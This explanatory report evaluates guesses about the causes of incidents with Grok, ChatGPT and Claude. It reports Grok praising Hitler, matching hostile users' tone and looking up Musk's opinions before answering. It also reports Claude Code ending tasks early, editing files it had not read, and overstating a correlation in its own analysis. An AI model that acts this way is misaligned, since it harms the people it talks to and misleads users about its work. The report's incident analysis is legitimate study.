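xAI said that the unauthorised change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and had violated its policies and values. Whoever made it had got round the company's review of prompt changes. xAI promised more checks on employees' edits and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.

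The statement did not include the text of the instruction, name the person who added it or explain how that person had avoided the review. It also did not make clear why Grok brought up South Africa under posts about baseball. The instruction may have told Grok to raise the subject everywhere, or its author may have meant it only for questions about South Africa and worded it badly.

Some reports made xAI's statement sound more specific than it was. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1072*, CNN wrote that xAI had blamed a "rogue employee". The statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, doesn't contain that phrase, though Grok had used it in a joking reply to a user. xAI did imply that an employee was responsible by promising to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

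The prompts on GitHub could not fill these gaps, because xAI began publishing them after it had restored the earlier version. One of them told Grok to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" when users asked it to explain a post, according to a Verge story copied by techyes. In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, the propaganda researcher DiResta warned that publishing the prompts might be "transparency theater" and might end as soon as it embarrassed Musk. But the prompts were useful two months later, when outsiders could compare them with xAI's explanation of Grok's antisemitic posts.

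### Marks for the technical guesses

xAI's statement is both its first statement and the fullest account available, so it has no row in the table. It is a bare company assertion, and the part about the prompt suited the company. Retraining a model usually takes a team, but one person can edit a prompt, so a prompt edit fits the claim that nobody had approved the change. The behaviour and the later experiments also point to the prompt, which makes the marks for the layer somewhat firmer than the others.

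| Source | Explanation | Layer | Mechanism | Specific change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guzdial | Text about "white genocide" added in front of users' questions | Right | Right | Right |
| Riedl | System prompt, or else further training or altered activity | Partly right | Partly right | No claim |
| Fraser | Instruction to a separate model that briefs Grok | Right | Partly right | Partly right |
| Kellogg | Amplified neurons, as in Golden Gate Claude | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
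| Graham | A recently applied patch | No claim | No claim | Partly right |

Guzdial gets full marks because he identified the kind of edit and its subject, even though nobody outside xAI knows the exact words. Whether the company had approved the edit, as he apparently assumed, is a separate question. Fraser was right that hidden instructions caused the replies, but xAI said the change was to the reply bot's prompt. If xAI was speaking loosely and also meant the model that wrote the analysis, Fraser deserves higher marks.

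Kellogg's posts are first-day guesses. Graham's post almost certainly is too, since Nolan and Smith quoted it less than 29 hours after the edit. Graham's post would miss the 24-hour limit only if someone had publicly described the replies within about five hours of the edit. None of these people gave a probability, although Kellogg sounded certain.

### Whether Musk ordered the edit

Many people also guessed who was responsible. On Wednesday evening, SiliconANGLE called it "very possible" that Musk had told his team to tinker with Grok. Before xAI released its statement, Landymore wrote that Musk was exactly the kind of person who would do this, though nobody could say for certain. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, published after the statement, made the most detailed case.

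Musk was born in South Africa and had often promoted the claim that white farmers there were victims of genocide. On 13 May, the day before the edit, he shared a video of white crosses along a South African road and commented, "So many crosses." The original post said each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it replied that the crosses commemorated farmers of all races.

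Gizmodo also recalled that in 2023, after a Super Bowl post by President Joe Biden received 29 million impressions and Musk's received 9 million, Musk flew to San Francisco to demand changes to Twitter's algorithm. His posts then flooded users' feeds. This shows that he had interfered with a product for personal reasons before.

The time of the edit is much weaker evidence. People joked that Musk must have been awake at 3:15 a.m., but he was travelling to Qatar, where it was 1:15 p.m. The hour therefore doesn't rule him out, but it doesn't point to him in particular either, because it was also daytime in Europe and South Africa.

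Grok's correction about the crosses is the best of this evidence because it offers a reason for an edit on that subject at that time. But an employee who had seen the exchange could have made the edit to please Musk. Gizmodo acknowledged this when it wrote that it had no proof of his involvement. VentureBeat's other possibilities included a protest by a disgruntled employee and a failed experiment. The refugees' arrival was in the news that week, so anyone at xAI, not just Musk, could have had the subject in mind.

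xAI's word "unauthorized" does not settle the question either. An order from the owner might seem authorised by definition, but an edit made on his orders could still have bypassed the company's review and broken its rules. xAI also had an obvious interest in not naming him.

DiResta noted that this was the second time xAI had attributed a political change in Grok to someone acting alone. The February edit protected Musk from criticism, and the one in May took up a cause he had promoted. That pattern makes an unrelated accident less likely. But employees could have made the edits by guessing what Musk wanted, without direct orders from him, so the guess that he ordered the May edit is neither confirmed nor refuted. Even a log showing whose account changed the prompt might not show whether he had asked for it.

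## Grok's praise of Hitler and its searches for Musk's opinions, July 2025

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the South Africa replies in May, so by July outsiders could read instructions they had previously had to guess. Two incidents that month show how much this helped. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler on X, and many people blamed a sentence in the published prompt that does not appear in xAI's later explanation. Three days later, users watched the new Grok 4 search for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. They found nothing in its prompt that told it to do so, and their guess about the cause held up better.

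### From Hollywood to Hitler

In June, Musk had promised to rewrite Grok and asked X users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true. The suggestions included Holocaust denial, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). On 4 July, he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". The next day, Grok was telling users that Jewish people dominated the leadership of Hollywood studios.

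At 7:01 p.m. New York time on Sunday 6 July, xAI added several lines to Grok's published prompt, as The Verge reported the next day in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. xAI told Grok in one line to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and in another to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as it could substantiate them.

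The worst replies came on Tuesday 8 July. A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a flood in Texas "future fascists". Grok wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in left-wing activism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) also quotes a reply approving of camps. In other replies, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game villain.

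xAI switched the bot off that afternoon, Pacific time. Its first message, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), promised to block hate speech before Grok posted it. The message mentioned improving the model's training but did not say what had gone wrong.

### The sentence in the published prompt

By then, outsiders were pointing to the line about politically incorrect claims as a cause. Zvi Mowshowitz's 9 July roundup, *No, Grok, No*, quoted a user called Rohit, who thought this line had caused "today's Hitler shenanigans". NPR reported the same day that the behaviour appeared to stem from the weekend's prompt update.

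Late on Tuesday, xAI deleted the line from the published file. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick pointed this out on Bluesky, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*. A company would probably delete a sentence that reporters were quoting whether or not it had caused the posts, so the deletion doesn't show that the line was to blame. Since xAI had also switched off the bot, outsiders couldn't test whether Grok behaved better without the line.

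Two experts explained how one sentence might have such a large effect. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that if you "turn the dial for politically incorrect", you get a flood of such posts. Mark Riedl, who had also suspected the prompt in May, said that adding words to a prompt often has very little effect but sometimes pushes a model over a tipping point. Morrow and Eadicicco report in *Grok's antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots* that Riedl also thought Grok must have learned from conspiracy theories, perhaps on forums like 4chan.

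On 10 July, Willison called the lines about media bias and political incorrectness his "best guess" at the root of the problem. He then added an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small prompt edit could not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Mowshowitz made the same argument, saying he was very confident that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would not have behaved like this with the line in their prompts.

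That is a good reason to doubt that the line was enough by itself, but a weaker reason to rule out the prompt altogether, because it might have contained other, stronger instructions. The Verge had warned on 7 July that xAI could have made unpublished changes.

### Retraining and manipulation

Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was more likely. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he said that relying on one sentence of a prompt to prevent Nazi rhetoric would be like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. Jesse Glass, a researcher at Decide AI, suspected that xAI had trained Grok on a disproportionate amount of extremist text.

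Under this theory, Musk's request for "divisive facts" could have been a source of training data. Another version drew on research into emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly on one task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. Mowshowitz considered fine-tuning the default explanation, perhaps combined with changes to the prompt.

He also reported a clue that pointed away from retraining. By all accounts, only the public @grok bot had gone wrong, while the Grok that people used in a private tab was behaving normally. Retraining could hardly be the cause if both ran the same model, but outsiders did not know whether they did. Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, suspected that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 on the public account before its official launch. Max Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* describes Walls's reasoning.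 Grok had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person as if it were Musk, and Grok 4 also turned out to be unusually focused on Musk.

On 9 July, Musk blamed the users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". This was the developer's first explanation, because xAI's message the day before had given no cause.

Some users had been trying to provoke Grok. Mowshowitz warned that posts could contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot might not show everything the bot had read. But manipulation explains some replies better than others. According to CBS News, Grok admitted several times that it had misidentified "Cindy Steinberg", then went back to making antisemitic comments about her, sometimes in the same conversation. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* noted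 that some posts came without clear prompting. Messing thought Musk's explanation was partly right but incomplete.

Several people came closer by looking at the bot's inputs. CBS reported that users told each other Grok seemed to be taking information from far-right troll accounts. Walls noticed that a larger edit to the published prompt two days earlier had removed warnings about posts on X and web search results. Mowshowitz suggested that xAI might have trained the bot to take on the persona of whatever surrounded it. He also thought the replies could escalate because each extreme reply makes the next more likely, as Branwen had argued about Bing.

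### The old instructions

xAI published its detailed account in the night of 11 to 12 July. It said the cause was an update to code "upstream" of the bot, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July. The update had added a set of old, discarded instructions to what the model read. They remained active for about 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m. on Tuesday.

*Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces the account, includes the full list of restored instructions. Grok was to mention any news or backstory related to a post, avoid stating the obvious and be "maximally based". To find the harmful ones, xAI used ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see whether the fault disappears. Willison (2025) quoted the three lines that the company singled out:

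- Grok should speak bluntly and not worry about offending "people who are politically correct".
- Grok should work out a post's "tone, context and language" and match them in its reply.
- Grok should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not repeat what the post already contained.

xAI said that these lines made Grok put engaging the user above its "core values" and reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought out in a thread, including hate speech. For instance, suppose someone posts a sneering joke about a surname and tags Grok. The bot reads the post, matches its tone and avoids repeating the joke, so it adds something new in the same spirit. Its reply becomes part of the thread. The next user asks for more, and Grok now has two hostile posts to match. Microsoft had blamed mirrored tone for some of Bing's hostility in 2023, but the Grok bot had an explicit instruction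 to do it.

The published line that outsiders had blamed was not among the three, or anywhere else in the restored list. It resembled the first of the three, since both encouraged Grok to defy political correctness, but only the published line required Grok to substantiate its claims. The other two concerned tone rather than politics. Willison, who noticed that xAI had never published the old instructions, corrected his post on 12 July.

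The dates also favour xAI's account. The published line appeared 31 hours before the code update, and the praise of Hitler followed the update within a day. This is only moderate evidence, because the Steinberg posts also gave users an unusually good occasion to provoke the bot on Tuesday. On 15 July, xAI restored the line about politically incorrect claims, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. xAI is unlikely to have done that if its own tests had shown that the line made Grok praise Hitler.

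### What the account leaves open

xAI's explanation is detailed enough to count as a post-mortem, but outsiders could check little of it. Nobody outside the company had seen the old instructions in use, and xAI did not publish the results of its ablations. It even quoted an instruction to "follow the tone and context", wording that does not appear in its own list.

The ablations may also have missed a combination of causes. For most of Tuesday, the old instructions and the newly published line were probably both in use. Even if removing the old instructions was enough to stop the hateful replies, they might not have caused such replies without the new line. xAI must also have used the old instructions before it discarded them. If Grok did not praise Hitler then, something else had changed since, such as the model, the rest of the prompt or the posts it was reading.

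The account does not cover Grok's replies about Hollywood, which came before both the code update and the appearance of the new lines on GitHub. xAI updated the published file by hand, so the lines might have been running before they appeared there. If the replies came before the lines were running, they need another explanation, and whatever Musk had announced on 4 July is an obvious candidate.

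xAI said the update was independent of the underlying language model, but on 12 July Musk complained of "garbage" in the foundation model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Both statements can be true if the base model had absorbed hateful text and the old instructions brought it out. In that case, Glass and Riedl were right that the training data mattered, but the data cannot explain why the behaviour started that Tuesday.

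### Marks for the guesses about the Hitler replies

The marks below are based on xAI's account, in which an error in code set off the incident by changing the text that the model read. The fault therefore belongs to the instructions layer.

| Source | Explanation | Layer | Mechanism | Specific change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rohit, 8 July | The published line about politically incorrect claims | Right | No claim | Wrong |
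| Walls, by 9 July | A larger prompt edit that removed warnings about X posts, or fine-tuning | Partly right | Partly right | Wrong |
| Mowshowitz, 9 July | Mainly fine-tuning, with help from the prompt and the surrounding posts | Partly right | Partly right | No claim |
| Mahadevan, 9 July | The published line, in a model trained on X posts | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
| Musk, 9 July | A bot too compliant with its users | No claim | Partly right | No claim |
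| Willison, 10 July | Two lines of the published prompt | Right | No claim | Wrong |
| Messing, before xAI's account | A change in training | Wrong | No claim | No claim |
| Glass, before xAI's account | Too much extremist text in training | Undecided | Undecided | No claim |
| Riedl, before xAI's account | The published line, which tipped over a model trained on conspiracy theories | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
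| Read, before xAI's account | A bad prompt, new training data and imitation of Musk | Partly right | Undecided | No claim |

Rohit's post is a first-day guess. None of the guesses came with a probability. If the published line contributed, the rating for the four people who blamed it would change from "wrong" to "partly right" on the specific change.

Access to the prompt clearly helped people identify which layer of the system caused the behavior. Everyone who relied mainly on the published file got the layer right, while people who argued from general knowledge of training did worse. But the file also led its readers to blame the wrong sentence, because it contained a provocative instruction from the weekend in question and lacked the instructions that xAI later blamed.

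Musk was partly right about the mechanism, because xAI's account also described a bot that followed users' lead too readily. But he left out the company's part in making it do so. After xAI's apology, the historian Angus Johnston continued to dispute that users had simply manipulated Grok, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*.

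### Willison's test of Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on the evening of 9 July. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own. Gizmodo's *Researchers find Grok 4 checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions* credits the data scientist Jeremy Howard with the discovery, though Willison traced it back through several other users. In Howard's video, the words "Considering Elon Musk's views" appear while Grok works on a question about Israel and Palestine. It consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, then answered "Israel". Howard wrote that less sensitive questions did not have this effect.

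Willison paid for an account and tried it himself on 11 July, as his post *Grok* (2025) describes. He asked Grok 4, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict", and told it to answer in one word. Grok displayed its searches and a summary of its reasoning, which included a statement that it had no personal opinions. It then searched the web for Musk's stance, and X for posts from his account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

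The obvious possible cause was an instruction in the system prompt, so Willison asked Grok to print the prompt. It instructed Grok to look for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" on controversial questions. It also included the line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI had just deleted from the older bot's prompt. Neither the prompt nor the search tool's instructions, which Willison requested separately, mentioned Musk. He doubted that Grok had left anything out, because the prompt allowed it to discuss its instructions if a user explicitly asked.

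He then followed another user's suggestion and replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support". This time Grok ran three web searches and two searches of X, then produced a long answer with a table of arguments for each side, although the prompt had asked for a single word.

Willison concluded that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for its own, probably because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

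Another user had asked the same question, and Grok reportedly searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's, then answered "Palestine". This fits Willison's explanation quite well. A model looking for evidence of Grok's views might search for either its own statements or its owner's, whereas a model instructed to consult Musk would have little reason to search for its own.

Other people reached similar conclusions. Kellogg, who had wrongly blamed amplified neurons for the South Africa replies, said that the new behaviour, unlike earlier incidents caused by prompt changes, seemed "baked into the core of Grok". He thought Grok had somehow come to believe that its values must match Musk's, according to an interview quoted in SFist's *The Grok Chatbot Is Apparently Programmed to Check for Elon Musk's Opinions* (2025). Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois,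 suggested that Grok interpreted "Who do you support?" as a question about xAI's leadership. The Siebel School's *xAI will "Stick a band aid" on Grok chatbot* (2025) does not date the remark, so it gets no mark. Read added that the word "stakeholders" in the prompt might play a part, since Grok's displayed reasoning seemed to count Musk as one.

### xAI's changes in mid-July

By 13 July, xAI had added a note to Grok's prompt saying that forming opinions from its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". The note also said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). This supports the view that the behaviour came from the model rather than an instruction, because xAI could have deleted a bad instruction.

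xAI's fuller explanation, published on 15 July, was almost the same as Willison's. xAI said that when a user asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion but, knowing it was Grok 4 by xAI, searched for what the company or Musk might have said, to align itself with them. xAI added an instruction that Grok's answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

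The same statement described a second fault. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme from the week before. As with Bing in 2023, publicity about one fault had contributed to another. Willison (2025) found the fix in a separate file, where xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching for them.

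Willison and Kellogg were right about the layer and the mechanism of the searches for Musk's views. They made no claim about a specific change, and xAI did not name one. xAI's confirmation is weaker than it looks, because Willison's post had been public for four days and xAI could have adopted a popular explanation that suited it. The only evidence that the habit was unintended is also xAI's word. xAI could have deliberately trained Grok to agree with Musk, and the searches would have looked much the same.

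### Why the test was better evidence than the prompt

Willison was wrong about the cause of the Hitler replies on 10 July but right about the cause of the searches the next day. The main difference was that he could test the searches while they were still happening.

Someone who reads a chatbot's prompt after an incident will usually find a line that could have caused it. Suppose the published file was certain to contain a provocative political line if such a line had caused the Hitler replies. Suppose also that xAI was editing Grok's politics so often that the file had a 70% chance of containing one even if something else had caused them. Finding one would then multiply the odds that such a line was the cause by only 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4.

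If an instruction to consult Musk had caused Grok 4's searches, there might be a 20% chance that the prompt Grok printed would leave it out. If there was no such instruction, the prompt would certainly not include one. Finding nothing therefore favours the theory without an instruction by 1 / 0.2, or 5 to 1. An instruction to check Musk's views on controversial topics should also usually apply to both wordings of the question, so suppose the chance of Grok skipping him in the second version was 20% with the instruction and 80% without it. That multiplies the odds by 4, to 20 to 1. These figures are invented, and an instruction that applied only to questions about Grok's own opinion would also have produced the difference between the wordings. The odds would then fall back to 5 to 1, which is still far better than 1.4.

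The visible searches also ruled out much speculation. A search is an action the system takes, unlike Gemini's description of how it had changed a request for leprechauns, and Willison could see the query and the results. The trace showed that Grok had looked for Musk's posts, but not why.

Other people could repeat the test and vary it. The Decoder reported that TechCrunch saw a similar search for Musk's views when it asked about immigration, but that a question about the best type of mango produced none. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes another user's trace, in which Grok wrote that it was considering "alignment with Elon Musk's view" because xAI had built it. But these were only a handful of runs, and Grok can answer the same question differently each time. Willison tried the "should" version once, and dozens of runs of each wording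 would have given a much better estimate of the difference between them.

### The uses and limits of a published prompt

Published prompts were more useful for experiments than for picking out a suspicious sentence. The New York Times ran old versions of Grok's prompt through xAI's API and tested each version with 41 political questions from a survey by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the prompt of 6 July, it associated the left with more violence.

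This supports an early guess about a milder problem, Grok's shift to the right. On the morning of 8 July, before the Hitler replies drew wide attention, Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI attributed the shift to Grok's new prompt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). The guess may not fit every example, because in the exchange where Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental", one user remarked that the published prompt had not changed and suspected that the cause was the sources Grok was retrieving.

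The New York Times also found that a prompt had only limited influence on Grok's answers. By 11 July, the answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions but to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The experiment tested only the published text, so it could not reproduce the instructions that xAI's code had added on 8 July or the threads that the bot was reading at the time.

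Willison urged xAI to update its repository automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Automatic updates would have shown whether the 6 July lines were in use before they appeared on GitHub, although recording only the prompt file could still have missed text added by other code. In 2026, Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the system prompts of its chat products.

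## Nonsense from ChatGPT and weaker answers from Claude, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders could at least read Grok's published prompt, even if it misled some of them. They have nothing similar for the software that runs a model, and they see its faults only as worse answers. In three incidents between 2024 and 2026, users had little evidence beyond those answers.

### ChatGPT's nonsense in February 2024

On Tuesday 20 February 2024, users posted screenshots of ChatGPT giving what Gizmodo called wild, nonsensical answers. At 6:40 p.m. New York time, OpenAI announced that it was investigating. It identified the problem seven minutes later, according to its log, but did not publish the cause until 8:02 p.m. on Wednesday.

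That left outsiders about a day to guess. The obvious guesses were that OpenAI had set the temperature too high or had released a faulty new version of the model. To see how a high temperature differs from the fault that OpenAI later described, suppose the text so far is "She put the kettle on the" and the model is choosing among three words.

| Next word | Correct score | Chance at temperature 1 | Chance at temperature 3 | Score after a faulty calculation | Chance at temperature 1 |
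|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 6 | 88% | 59% | 6 | 47% |
| table | 4 | 12% | 30% | 4 | 6% |
| roof | 1 | under 1% | 11% | 6 | 47% |

A higher temperature makes "roof" more likely, but "stove" remains the most likely word at any setting. A faulty calculation can make "roof" as likely as "stove", or more likely. Once the model picks "roof", the word becomes part of the text, and the model has to continue a sentence about a kettle on a roof. After a few such steps, the reader sees gibberish and can't tell whether the temperature or a faulty calculation caused it.

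OpenAI blamed an update that it called "an optimization to the user experience". The update caused arithmetic errors on some GPUs, which made the model pick slightly wrong token numbers. Tokens with neighbouring numbers may have unrelated meanings, so a slightly wrong number can produce a completely wrong word. OpenAI did not say whether the bug corrupted the scores, as in the table, or made the model pick the wrong number from correct scores.

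The temperature guess was right about the layer, because the serving software applies the temperature. It was partly right about the mechanism, since ChatGPT was choosing words that should have been very unlikely, but it was wrong about the specific change. The guess about a new model was wrong about both the layer and the change, although it was reasonable to suspect some kind of update. No dated post by a named person has turned up for either guess, so these marks apply to the ideas and not to any particular person. OpenAI's explanation gets no mark because there is no other detailed account to check it against.

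A news report archived by the AI Incident Database called the replies "mass hallucinations". That term usually means fluent but false statements, which a model can produce even when everything is running normally. It drew attention to the model, but the fault was in the arithmetic.

### Suspicions about Claude in summer 2025

Anyone could see that ChatGPT had broken, but Claude's decline in August 2025 was much harder to recognise because most of its answers were still good. Anthropic at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual ones, and it investigated only when they became more frequent late in the month.

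Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power by replacing the model with a cheaper one or by quantizing it. Quantizing a model means storing its numbers with fewer digits so that it needs less hardware, which can make its answers slightly worse. The suspicion had some basis. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, later acknowledged capacity problems throughout much of July and August, according to InfoQ. Willison (2025) noted in *Anthropic status* that Anthropic had already reported a serving fault that affected two versions of Claude Opus for 56.5 hours.

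In its first explanation, on 9 September, Anthropic listed two bugs and wrote that it never intentionally made its models worse "as a result of demand or other factors". Three days later it added that the second bug had also affected Claude Opus 3. On 17 September it published the full account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), which described three bugs and repeated the denial without the word "intentionally": "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."

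### The three bugs

From 5 August, the first bug sent some requests of ordinary length to servers meant for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could read up to a million tokens at once. Anthropic did not explain why those servers gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers sent many more to the wrong ones.

The second bug resembled the ChatGPT bug. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. An optimisation meant to speed up the servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

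The third bug removed good tokens instead of adding bad ones. Before Claude draws a token, the software keeps just enough of the most probable candidates for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and discards the rest. Ranking all the candidates takes time because the model is spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k. It was supposed to make mistakes only near the bottom of the ranking, where they hardly matter.

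But the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips, contained a bug that sometimes made the shortcut return completely wrong results, and it could even lose the most probable token. In the kettle example, losing "stove" would leave "table" with a 95% chance. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this bug, but Anthropic removed the workaround in late August 2025 because it thought it had fixed the underlying problem. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

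| Bug | Period | Models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Rare tokens made likely | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| Likely tokens lost | Late August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Not published |

The percentages for the first bug make it look smaller than it was for regular users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If each session had a 16% chance of being misrouted, 29% of people with two sessions would have had at least one misrouted session (1 − 0.84² = 0.29). At 0.8%, it would take about 45 sessions to reach the same figure. Misrouting also tended to continue within a conversation, because later messages usually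 went to the same server as the first.

The bugs' effects also depended on where people bought access to Claude. The routing bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and fewer than 0.0004% on Google's. The other two bugs affected neither service. If a user had run the same tasks on Anthropic's servers and on Amazon's, a consistent difference would have suggested that the cause was on Anthropic's servers. It would not have ruled out the popular suspicion that Anthropic was running a compressed model, because Anthropic could have done so only on its own servers.

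### Marks for the suspicions about Claude

On 9 September, Anthropic answered the accusation that it was saving computing power, so the accusation was made before then. The more specific claims, that it was using a compressed or cheaper model, are harder to date. This report counts compression as a serving fault because it concerns how a company runs a model it has already trained.

| Source | Explanation | Layer | Mechanism | Specific change |
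|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some users | A compressed copy of the model | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Other users | A cheaper model in place of the advertised one | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Anthropic, 9 September | Two unrelated bugs | Partly right | No claim | Partly right |

These marks are based on a detailed post-mortem. Outsiders could examine the compiler bug it described, because Anthropic published code that reproduced it, but they couldn't check the percentages or the denial.

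The users who suspected a cost-saving measure were closer than the table suggests. Two of the three bugs involved methods for running the model faster. After the third, Anthropic switched to the exact calculation and "accepted the minor efficiency impact". By Anthropic's account, it had been trying to get the same answers with less computation and had made a mistake. A user who saw only the answers could not have distinguished this mistake from a decision to accept worse answers.

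Users did better at noticing the decline. Anthropic's tests had missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where things went wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. Jason Clinton's assurance in 2024 that the model is a file that never changes could have remained true while Claude got worse.

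### The log analysis of April 2026

The next spring, complaints centred on Claude Code, and one included far more data than usual. According to VentureBeat, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, filed it on Claude Code's GitHub page on 2 April 2026. She posted under a pseudonym, but journalists traced the account to her through a link on LinkedIn. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quoted her as saying Claude could not "be trusted to perform complex engineering".

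The data came from the programmer Ben Vanik, who posted the analysis separately. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (Vanik, 2026) covered 6,852 session files from four projects between 30 January and 1 April. The files contained 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as opening or editing a file, and 17,871 blocks of Claude's reasoning. Claude itself did the analysis and wrote the text.

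The main claim was that Claude was reasoning much less before it acted. From early March, Claude Code increasingly hid the reasoning, and from 12 March none of it was visible. But each block of reasoning still carried a signature, a string of characters that tends to be longer when the reasoning is longer. In 7,146 blocks where both were visible, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971, so Claude used the signature to estimate the length of the hidden reasoning. The estimated median length fell from about 2,200 characters up to 8 February to 720 in late February, a drop of 67%. After 12 March it was about 600.

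Other measures concerned what Claude did:

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files it had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |

Editing a file without reading it is likely to break something, and Vanik found that Claude had inserted new code in the middle of existing comments. He also had to interrupt Claude more often.

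### How much the logs could show

These figures are much better evidence of a decline than a screenshot of one bad answer, but they have weaknesses. The 72 edits that touched unread files were 6.2% of the early period's total, so that period had only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 from 8 to 23 March.

Vanik also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running five to ten or more across ten projects by early March. New projects and less supervision could have led to more mistakes even if Claude had stayed the same. They do not explain the whole decline, because the number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before he expanded.

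Vanik had written a script that kept Claude from ending a task early with phrases such as "good stopping point" or "known limitation". It triggered 173 times in 17 days after 8 March and supposedly never before. This is one of the most striking figures but also one of the least useful, because he had added each phrase after Claude tried to stop too soon. The list was therefore bound to fit the later sessions better than the earlier ones.

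To explain the decline, Claude wrote in the analysis that the hiding of the reasoning "correlates precisely" with the loss of quality, although its own figures showed that most of the drop came in February, before the hiding began. Claude also inferred that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to how busy its servers were.

The evidence for rationing came from comparing hours of the day. If load were the cause, Claude should have reasoned more outside American working hours. But after 8 March, it reasoned 17.7% less in the evening and at night than during the working day. Claude acknowledged that this went against the theory, but argued that reasoning now varied far more from hour to hour. The longest hourly median signature was 2.6 times the length of the shortest before the change, and 8.8 times afterwards.

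That increase depends on very few observations. The highest value, at 1 a.m., came from 13 reasoning blocks, and the second highest, at 6 a.m., from 50. Most other hours had several hundred. Without those two hours, the medians range from 988 to 2,616, and the ratio is 2.6 again. The logs are therefore good evidence that Claude was reasoning less, but almost no evidence that how much it reasoned depended on load.

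### Anthropic's first replies

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied around 6 April on GitHub and on the forum Hacker News. He said that hiding the reasoning changed only what users saw and saved time, because Claude Code no longer had to summarise it. Stored transcripts would lack the reasoning, so analysing them with a model might give the false result that there had been none.

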